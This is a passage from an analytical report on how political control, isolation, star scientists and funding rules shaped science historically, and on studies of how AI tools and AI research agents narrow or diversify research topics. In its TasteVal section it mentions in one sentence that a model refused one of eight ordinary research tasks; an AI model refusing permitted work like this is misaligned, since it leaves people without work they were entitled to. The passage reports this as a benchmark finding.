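The war explains the delays up to 1918, but scientists themselves prolonged the separation. Allied scientists organised a boycott to punish their German and Austrian colleagues for supporting the war, and founded an International Research Council that kept them out of associations and meetings. No German mathematicians attended the international congresses of 1920 and 1924, although 174 had attended the 1908 congress in Rome. The boycott officially ended in 1926. Evidently, a scientific community can cut itself off from outside criticism without a dictator ordering it to.

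Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, and used two worldwide directories of professors to find where the authors lived. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% compared with citations to work from the author's own country. Citations to foreign work from the author's own camp fell less.

Scientists were more likely to be unaware of their enemies' newer papers than to have read them and refused to cite them. If they had refused, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, but those citations did not fall.

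The two camps also began to study different things, or at least to describe their work differently. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using a technique that identifies related words, such as "manifold" and "topology", by how often they appear in the same contexts. After 1914, the similarity of titles to those from the enemy camp fell by almost half a standard deviation, relative to their similarity to titles from home. The gap did not close until about 1930. Leaving out chemistry, the subject most involved in weapons work, hardly changed the gap, so military research probably doesn't explain all of it.

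This kind of separation appears to reduce scientific output, at least in the short run, although in Zollman's model it could be useful because it keeps rival ideas alive. Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research before the war with scientists who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany, which led their subject. After 1914 they published about 30% fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative to American biologists.

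Scientists who had relied on the enemy camp's best work also produced less research that later earned a Nobel nomination. They introduced fewer new scientific words, such as "isotope" or "hormone", and fewer of their new words later appeared in American patents. Access to a very small part of the literature mattered most, since dependence on the most-cited 1% of foreign research had at least twice the effect of dependence on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost much more than the rest.

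A world war disrupts laboratories as well as the post, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of losing foreign journals. The economists therefore compared scientists in the same years and allowed for changes that affected whole camps, whole fields, or a field within one camp. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that scientists who relied on foreign work had died at a higher rate. Something unrelated to foreign journals could still have disrupted one field in one country, but to explain the results, this would have had to happen repeatedly in the fields that depended most on enemy research.

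This is the best statistical evidence on the fifth mechanism, comparison with work done elsewhere. Iaria and colleagues show that isolation can slow research even where scientists are otherwise free, though it did not ruin Soviet mathematics. Their data cannot settle Zollman's question, because his less connected communities were slower but sometimes more often right, and a count of papers measures only the slowdown. Iaria and colleagues say that the divergence of the two camps was not necessarily bad for science.

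### When a leading scientist dies

Dismissals and boycotts of scientists are deliberate. A field that one respected person dominates without threatening anybody is a harder case for the comparison with AI. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for the effects of such dominance by studying what happened when it suddenly ended. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

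The study began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. An algorithm grouped papers into small subfields by their keywords, titles and abstracts, without using collaboration or citation links. The scientists who died had been active in 3,076 of these subfields.

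One of the scientists was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died of cancer in 2003. In 1998 his laboratory published a paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, and the algorithm found 72 closely related papers. For comparison, the economists took papers from the same journal and year whose senior authors were still alive, such as one on the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They matched the papers roughly on citations and number of authors, and the scientists on age. Altogether they had 31,142 comparison subfields. Publication trends in the two groups were similar until the deaths.

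After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by roughly 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, shifted the same way.

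An increase of 8.6% is small. People who had never worked with the star published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so this is one extra paper roughly every three and a half years. But the extra papers were unusually influential. The number among the most-cited 1% of papers from their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

Most of the new authors came from other subfields rather than from among the star's old rivals, though many were experienced scientists. They worked on the usual questions of the star's field, but drew on more recent research and cited mainly work from outside the field. The field seems to have been missing useful ideas while its leader was alive.

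Azoulay and colleagues then asked how the stars had kept outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal, so direct control of money or publication can't explain much. The influx was about 13% in the subfields of the more eminent stars, those with above-median citations, and a statistically uncertain 4% in the others. They conclude that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to make outsiders choose another topic.

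They reach this conclusion mainly by ruling out alternatives, but they have not ruled out that the stars rejected outsiders' work as anonymous journal referees, without joining a panel. A leading scientist is an obvious choice of referee, and the data do not include referees' names. Outsiders may also have expected a hostile referee, in which case discouragement and gatekeeping would be hard to tell apart.

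A star scientist's influence could continue after their death. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, outsiders seemed to enter less often where researchers formed a close-knit group, or where the star's collaborators received much of the funding. There was no sign of an influx where those collaborators had held more seats than usual on NIH panels, although this group of subfields is small. These are only correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance. The pattern does resemble what happened after Lysenko's fall, when his followers kept his doctrine alive through appointments and teaching. In American medicine, however, the stars' followers had no police behind them and were often defending good science.

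This study bears on the independent choice of problems and on criticism without penalty. It shows that researchers may stay out of a leader's field even when they keep their jobs and their freedom to publish. That makes it more relevant to AI than the purges are, since a funder's AI system might also discourage work simply because applicants expect a poor score. But the comparison is loose, because a star scientist is one voice among several in a small subfield, and outsiders in the study could always find other topics and reviewers. If many funders used the same AI system, applicants would have fewer alternatives.

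The study also does not show that science would be better off without stars. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they wrote less in their previous subfields. Their papers generally added to earlier work rather than overturning it. The largest gains came where the star's programme had been losing momentum, and that star may have contributed a great deal to the subfield earlier. Azoulay and colleagues add that a leader's control could help a young field build on shared methods, and they decline to draw policy conclusions. They also warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where access to expensive machines matters more.

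### Funding that tolerates early failure

Outsiders may also avoid a risky problem because failure would hurt them too much. Suppose an experiment needs five years to show whether an idea works, and the laboratory must apply for more money after three. A sensible applicant will choose something that produces results sooner, even if the reviewers are fair. Stalin's deadline for new plant varieties was an extreme case of the same problem.

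*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two American ways of funding biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, gave selected scientists long-term support and let them change direction. NIH grants had short review cycles, results specified in advance and renewal rules that the economists called "unforgiving of failure". The sample included 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, whose work the economists followed until 2006, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The comparison group, according to Slate, had won prestigious early-career awards such as the Pew and Searle scholarships.

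The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. Their research topics also changed in ways that suggested they were trying new directions.

This is weaker evidence of cause than the other studies provide, because the institute chose its investigators for their promise. The economists tried to correct for this by estimating, from each scientist's earlier record, how likely the institute was to select them, and then giving more weight to unselected scientists who had looked like good candidates. This method, propensity-score weighting, can make the two groups alike in publications or prizes, but not in something that a selection committee noticed and the data don't record, such as an exciting unpublished idea. Even if the programme caused the whole difference, the money, the prestige or the freedom to change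 topics might have mattered as much as the tolerance of failure.

The study is still useful evidence about having several funders and letting scientists choose problems independently. The two funders supported similar scientists under different rules, and the scientists did different work. If every funder had used the NIH's rules, the study would have had no comparison group to show what those rules discouraged.

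### The missing study of Lysenkoism

Nobody appears to have published a comparable statistical study of Lysenkoism. Someone could count papers by Soviet geneticists before and after the August 1948 session and compare the change with that in Soviet chemistry or in genetics abroad. This would give a rough idea of how many careers the session interrupted, but it could easily miss the damage to knowledge.

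Lysenko's followers could publish freely and had good reason to cite him. A count of all Soviet papers on heredity might therefore show little decline, and Lysenko might look like the most influential scientist in the field. Even Luk'ianenko's wheat breeding would fall under Michurinist biology. Restricting the count to people trained as geneticists would avoid some of these errors, but a geneticist who had recanted and now published Michurinist papers would still appear fully productive.

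The studies of purges, isolation, stars and funding all measure output, citations or recognition, and none measures whether the papers were true. A field might publish 100 papers a year, ten of which rest on a false claim. If the claim's critics left, 30 of the 100 might rest on it a few years later and cite one another. Output would not have changed and citations may have risen, but the field would have become worse at correcting errors. Measures such as Nobel nominations and words that reach patents are somewhat better, since a false discovery is less likely to win a prize or help an inventor, but they cover only a small part of science.

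A direct test of whether political control makes scientific errors last longer would take claims now known to be false and record how long each one survived in places with and without such control. Historians can do this for a single claim, such as Lysenko's about vernalization. A statistical study would need hundreds, chosen without favouring the famous ones, and would still miss errors that nobody has found.

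## Publication records of scientists who use AI

Scientists have adopted AI without any government telling them to, and their publication records show some of what has changed. Because these scientists used AI as a tool, the records can show whether a popular tool draws a field towards a monoculture, but not what happens when AI systems set the agenda.

### Forty-one million papers

One of the largest studies is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods rather than apply them.

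To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model to distinguish papers in AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers, using only titles and abstracts. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers by hand to check its accuracy. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed AI papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

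Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. But teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior members, so these teams may train fewer newcomers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second language model, which turns each title and abstract into 768 numbers. These work like map coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from each field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, which covered a narrower range of topics in all six fields and in more than 70% of the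 200-plus subfields.

### How large a 4.63% contraction is

The 4.63% figure is a difference in distance, though the paper's summary calls it a shrinking of the "collective volume of scientific topics studied". There is no natural way to convert it into a number of topics, so it does not mean that science has lost one topic in every 22. On a flat map, a circle with a radius 4.63% shorter has about 9% less area. In 768 dimensions, the same change in radius would remove practically all of the volume, and science clearly has not shrunk that much.

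The figure also compares AI papers with other papers, not science after AI with science before it. At a rate of 0.75%, a field of 1,000 papers would contain seven or eight that used AI. Even if these were all on one topic, the rest would cover the same topics as before. The field would become narrower only if the AI users had left topics that nobody else took up. So the effect on science as a whole has probably been very small, though it could grow, since the share of biology papers that use AI rose about 52-fold between 1980 and 2025.

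Part of the 4.63% may come from the method. Both models use the papers' titles and abstracts. The first identifies AI papers by phrases such as "neural network", and the second measures how similar papers are, so two papers on unrelated diseases could look closer than they are because both mention neural networks. The distance to the farthest paper also depends on a single outlier in each sample. Outliers can't fully explain the result, though, because Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers were less evenly spread.

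*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also found AI-based work concentrated in fewer topics. The study used a different language model to sort 227 million works by the methods described in their abstracts. In most fields, journals had also retracted AI-based papers at substantially higher rates. This could be because these papers contain more errors, or because more readers check them, since they also attract more citations.

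The 22% fall in engagement is a fall in how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs cite each other when the earlier paper did not use AI, a 22% reduction would make it seven. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular work. Some of the fall may occur because a useful AI method attracts citations from fields such as botany and cardiology, whose researchers have no reason to read each other. Consistent with this, papers citing AI work covered slightly more ground (3.46%) than papers citing other work.

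### The pull of plentiful data

Hao and colleagues think scientists who use AI concentrate on topics with plentiful data. A model needs examples to learn from, so a scientist who wants to use one has a reason to choose a question for which examples already exist. The same pressure would lead a grant panel to favour a project on English over one on a language with few speakers.

In the supplementary notes to the preprint (2024), the researchers estimated how much data each topic had by counting words such as "data" and "dataset" in its titles and abstracts. Topics with more of these words had a larger share of AI papers, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's earlier citations and funding made almost no difference to that share.

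A correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between topics, and AI papers may raise the word count because they tend to mention data. When Hao and colleagues compared papers only within groups of topics that had similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range. Plentiful data may therefore do more to explain where scientists use AI than why their AI papers resemble one another.

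If data attract researchers, an AI that creates data where there were none should draw them to new topics. This seems to have happened with AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In July 2021 it gave biologists hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others, so biologists turned towards less-studied proteins. Early drug development has not followed so far. The study is better evidence of causation than a comparison of AI papers with other papers, because the release was sudden and helped research on some proteins much more than others. But it covers only one tool, which was unusually successful.

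### Who counts as an AI user

The large career advantages in the *Nature* study are weak evidence of how AI affects a scientist's career. Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published any AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with ten papers would have about a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 100 papers about a 53% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect on productivity.

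Hao and colleagues tried to correct for differences between the groups by comparing 11,019 scientists who began using AI in their third year with 1,926 who had similar early citations but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations a year and published 9.61% more papers, according to the supplementary notes. These gaps are far smaller than the original ratios of 4.84 for citations and 3.02 for papers, which suggests that most of the original gap came from differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. Even 9.61% may be too high, because scientists who publish little have fewer chances to publish a paper that uses AI, and so are more likely to be counted as never having used it.

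Much of the AI in the sample is also old. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a century-old way of summarising data. The study could therefore count a biologist who used either method in 1995 as an AI user, but it would miss one who asked a chatbot for a research question in 2024 and did not mention it. Hao and colleagues repeated the main analyses on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got consistent results, but that sample still mixes language models with older methods and is too recent to show effects on careers.

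### Language models and scientific output

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied scientists who write with language models. The study covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, learned how its word choices differed from people's, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They dated each author's adoption from the first paper that showed these differences.

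After authors started using a language model, they posted more papers than similar authors who showed no signs of using one. The increase was 36% on a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% on one for biology and 60% on one for social science. Across groups of authors, the increase ranged from 23.7% to 89.3%. It was largest for those with Asian names, probably because language models help most with writing in a second language.

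Some of this increase may again reflect who adopts AI and when. The method detects adoption only when an author posts a paper, so the recorded adoption date is likely to fall in a period when the author is posting often. Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish cause.

Their finding about quality matters more for error correction. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without a language model, but a worse chance for papers written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Good prose used to be some evidence, though weak, that a paper had been written with care. Reviewers who can no longer rely on it may look at an author's reputation instead, which would disadvantage outsiders, who already tend to stay out of fields with a dominant star scientist.

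But language models seem to have broadened what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached preprints through Bing opened books 26% more often than the trend among Google users would predict. Authors who adopted language models also cited more books, newer work and slightly less famous papers. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' findings, since scientists can read more widely while writing about fewer topics.

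### Whether fields have narrowed since 2022

If language models were already creating monocultures, whole fields should have become less varied after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring how much the technical terms in pairs of papers overlapped, using the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Variety hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but it had been falling almost steadily since 2015 as researchers concentrated on deep learning, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2022 would make an older trend look like an effect of language models.

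Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, largely because journals had begun to require similar standard statements about licences, data and each author's contribution. Bekkerman and colleagues found that many of the shared terms came from these statements, and removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the increase in similarity.

Other measures give mixed results. *More of the same?* (2026) finds that more papers now contain passages close in wording and meaning to other recent work. The increase was largest when scientists were rapidly adopting language models, but the study does not establish the cause. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) finds that abstracts from countries where English is not the main language lost more novelty after 2022 than abstracts from English-speaking countries. The former had started out more novel,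 so the gap in novelty narrowed. The study did not directly measure who used a language model.

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend among 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. Papers also became more evenly spread across some 3,000 topics in the major fields, which suggests that scientists weren't all branching out into the same topics. The scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI had worked more broadly than others even before 2022, and the gap then widened, so AI can explain at most part of the difference.

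AI papers can also be individually original and still resemble each other. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining earlier knowledge in new ways. If 50 teams each apply the same kind of neural network to a different disease, each combination may be new, but the field still comes to depend on one method.

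### Whether the topics AI prefers are gaining ground

Language models appear to favour some research topics. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) reports the quality scores that two models gave to published articles. One model gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells and lower scores to work on surveys, patients and students, which might reflect real differences in quality. But the two models' scores also differed systematically, for example on machine-learning research, so at least one model must be biased.

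To show that such preferences are changing science, researchers would have to record them, follow the favoured topics through the literature, and check whether those topics grew faster among scientists who consult the models. None of these studies does that, though two compare AI-written research ideas with what people later published.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems recent papers from 155 research areas and collected 219,655 ideas. They listed the most frequent keywords in each area's papers from the following year. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, while human papers that built on the same starting papers covered 36.5%.

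In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models search four areas of computing research as they stood at the end of 2025 and write proposals. They compared more than 90,000 of these proposals with human papers from 2026, using how well the human papers matched one another as the standard. The proposals reached only about 18% of that standard for ideas. The proposals matched the human papers more often on problems and motives than on methods.

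If researchers were following AI suggestions, both matches should have been closer. This is fairly good evidence that AI preferences don't yet determine what these fields study, but it can't rule out a slower influence. Neither comparison would detect a model's influence if it raised a topic from 5% to 7% of a field's papers. Zhong and colleagues tested small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and researchers may find stronger models' ideas more persuasive.

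### When a narrower range does harm

Nobody has shown that the narrowing in these records made science worse. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the range of topics and either citations or how far papers redirected later research. They take this to mean that variety does no harm, but they also found no benefit from it. They also accept that overlapping work may help scientists replicate results and settle important questions. Kitcher's model likewise includes cases where everyone should work on the best method.

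The harm would depend on which lines of work are lost, which an average can't show. A field that abandons ten dead ends narrows its range but loses little. Abandoning the one approach that could have exposed a false assumption would do more harm, yet it might hardly change the field's range. Overlap between researchers' work also helps to catch errors only if they read each other's work. Two teams that use the same AI method on the same data without checking each other's work may repeat the same mistake, and their agreement will look like a successful replication.

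## Experiments on AI systems choosing research questions

Publication records cannot show how AI systems would choose research questions, so researchers have begun to let these systems make part of the decision. The researchers then check how good the choices are and how much they vary.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its test gives models the problem and measures only how well they design and interpret experiments. The test has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

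The model under test describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the outcome and decides what to try next. Another AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code for both human and AI researchers, so programming skill gives nobody an advantage. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip made for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

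The score compares the computing time a model and the best expert need to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, the highest of 20 models. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The figure of 2.3 is imprecise. Scores on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend that the best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models seem to be improving more in how quickly they reach good results than in how good their results are.

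An AI system also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained no such component either, so the tasks may simply reward good combinations of known methods.

The experts were better at accounting for chance, which matters for error correction. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could more easily mistake luck for progress.

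TasteVal also gives researchers a clear score within minutes, which most research does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never worked without the rule. Slow feedback may also limit how much extra thinking helps. Opus 5.0 did better on TasteVal when it could reason for longer, but *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found no such benefit at decision points in long tasks, perhaps because the evidence that would settle those choices appears only in later work.

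### Choosing the goal

Once a goal is set, a researcher can check whether an experiment brought it closer. Choosing the goal means deciding what is worth knowing, and no score can settle that. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid materials for batteries. An AI system can search for materials that conduct ions well, but someone has already decided that conductivity is a more pressing problem than manufacturing the material.

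Most systems leave the choice of research question to people. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed systems known as AI scientists and found that people usually set the goal and check the finished work but do little in between. Leaving the question to people is partly a design choice, since the agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* wrote their own questions when people let them.

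There is less evidence that AI systems choose goals well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. It would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, because nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have worked.

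Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to score 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers from 2026, without saying which were which. The proposals scored almost as well as the papers on presentation (58 out of 100 against 62.5) but far lower on expected success (50 against 71). Proposals unlike any human paper did worst on expected success, which is some evidence against the hope that AI systems are finding good questions people have overlooked. However, the comparison favours people, because a published paper reports an idea somebody has already tried. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their scores.

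### Limits that builders report

The AI Scientist is an early automated system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers in a subfield of machine learning that the user names. Its builders, Yamada, Lange and colleagues, describe a test of the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). People selected the most promising outputs at each stage, and the builders submitted three of the resulting papers to a 2025 workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions. One paper scored high enough for acceptance. The builders also reported that the system produced naive or undeveloped ideas, faulty code, weak methods and inaccurate citations.

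Newer models have overcome some of these limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the research questions of two existing papers and asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents ran hundreds of hours of real experiments without trouble, and their literature review impressed both authors. But they did not substantively answer either question. They committed too quickly to unpromising approaches, even though the experimenters required them to explore for a minimum time first. The success of Opus 5.5 on TasteVal cannot show whether the latest models still do this, because TasteVal returns scores quickly and a model would soon see that an approach was bad.

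Agents also narrow their search during long projects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), ten teams of agents each worked on a different kind of AI misbehaviour. Most settled on one type of method partway through, and only a fifth of the improvement came after that. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) started eight runs of the same model from the same point on one problem. The runs got stuck on different approaches, and their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Someone who had seen only the worst run would have seen a long plateau and might have concluded that no better score was possible.

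### How alike the suggestions are

Combining models from different companies may do little to offset each model's habits, because their answers are often similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score about 0.1 and identical ones score 1. Answers to the same request from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

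*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this similarity comes from the shared request. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different ideas, but both are short metaphors about time. Pairs like this typically scored about 0.7. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the original study had not measured how varied people's answers are, and people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

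Bisht and colleagues applied the same measure to science in an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. They used 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one prompt, they gave the models a summary of a paper's experiments and asked which hypothesis the experiments tested. This question has a right answer, so the models should agree. In the other, they provided the full paper and asked for one new, testable hypothesis that went beyond its findings and addressed a gap or open question identified in the paper. They ran each prompt ten times per model and paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

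| Average similarity | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the paper's hypothesis, same model | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recovering the paper's hypothesis, different companies | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| New hypothesis, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New hypothesis, different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New hypotheses about different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

New hypotheses from different companies' models were thus almost as similar as repeated answers from one model. Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. In materials science, a set from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and a set with one hypothesis from each of ten models contained 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

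These results are good evidence that consulting more companies adds little variety, but weaker evidence that the variety is low to begin with. The scores of 0.64 and 0.69 are slightly below the 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, although that study used a different kind of request. In materials science, even hypotheses about ten different papers counted as only 6.5 distinct ideas, so the measure seems to undercount. Nobody asked ten scientists to extend the same papers, and having to find a gap in a particular paper would narrow their answers too.

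Tang and Yang do compare AI ideas with human papers. Within a research area, the average distance between AI ideas was 7.5% shorter than between human papers, and AI ideas were more alike in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. Most of the models they tested were small, but the gap was widest for OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4. The AI ideas also stayed closer than later human papers did to the five papers each system started from. This comparison is less fair, because the AI systems received all five papers, while a human paper needed to cite only one of them.

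### How better choices can leave a field worse off

Suppose ten scientists each pick a different question and have a 25% chance of answering it. On average, the field answers 2.5 questions. Now suppose they all ask an AI, which suggests only four different questions among the ten of them, each with a 40% chance of being answered. If putting more scientists on a question does not improve its chances, the field answers 1.6 questions on average, fewer than before, even though each question is more likely to be answered. For the field to answer more questions than it did without the AI, the AI's questions would need a success rate above 62.5%.

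If only the first team to answer a question gets credit, the overlap lowers each scientist's chance of credit from 25% to 16%. An ambitious scientist would then do better to ignore the advice, like the chemists in Kitcher's model who move to the less crowded method. But scientists would first have to know that others had received the same advice, and they may not notice. The overlap would do less harm if extra teams made a question more likely to be answered or checked one another's results.

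TasteVal could not detect such a loss because it scores each attempt separately and gives everyone working on a task the same goal. Bisht and colleagues measured how similar the hypotheses were but not whether they were true, so *The hypothesis hivemind* could not show whether the loss is worth accepting. The two results are therefore compatible, but they come from different kinds of choice. No experiment has yet shown an AI system both beating experts at choosing goals and narrowing a field.

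### Ways to widen the range

Changing the prompt is the simplest remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for example, to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers that an AI labeller could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had more success with ideas for consumer products. They attribute low variety partly to fixation and partly to the fact that separate sessions of a model draw on the same knowledge, while different people know different things. Prompts that addressed both problems produced more varied ideas than people did. Low variety is therefore not inevitable, though product ideas, unlike scientific hypotheses, do not have to fit existing evidence.

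Mixing models helps only a little. In Tang and Yang's data, the gap with human papers was about a third smaller when the ideas being compared came from different models.

Giving a model different papers to read in each session works better. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. When a model based its ideas on the same eight papers, the ideas were 5.6 to 17.9% less varied than those it produced without any papers. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, four of their five ways of selecting papers made the ideas 10.2 to 18.1% more varied. This advantage disappeared on average in models from 2026, mainly because the ideas these models produced without papers had become more varied. Newer models may need less help with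 variety, although the wide gap for GPT-5.4 is evidence against this.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, assigning each agent a topic raised a measure of idea diversity in research on machine-learning systems from 49% to 83% for K2 Horizon, an open model. Human papers scored 85%. But the experimenters assigned topics according to how common they already were in the literature, with extra weight on recent years. This method spreads agents across the existing field but doesn't lead them to neglected parts of it.

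Agents that can see one another's results may need repeated intervention to keep them exploring. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 automated experiments, reports that a shared leaderboard led agents to concentrate on one successful model. They searched more widely again when "diversity budgets" made them explore. This resembles Zollman's finding that shared results can end exploration too early.

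Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, tried to reduce repetition across a whole community. Their system drew up several possible projects for each of 95 AI researchers, scored how well each project suited the person, and marked down projects that resembled suggestions already made to others. The average similarity between a suggestion and its closest match fell from 0.663 to 0.608, while the suggestions kept 99.9% of their suitability score. An AI assigned the suitability scores, so the researchers might have disagreed with them. The method also requires one system to have access to everyone's suggestions. This gives its operator some of the powers of Kitcher's philosopher-monarch, although researchers could still refuse the advice.

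## Experiments on AI systems judging proposals, papers and proofs

Scientists can ignore an AI system's suggestions, but a system that judges their proposals and papers has more power over them. Researchers have tested AI judges mostly by comparing the systems' verdicts with those of experts. This works poorly when experts disagree, as they do about grant applications.

### Scoring 2,267 grant applications

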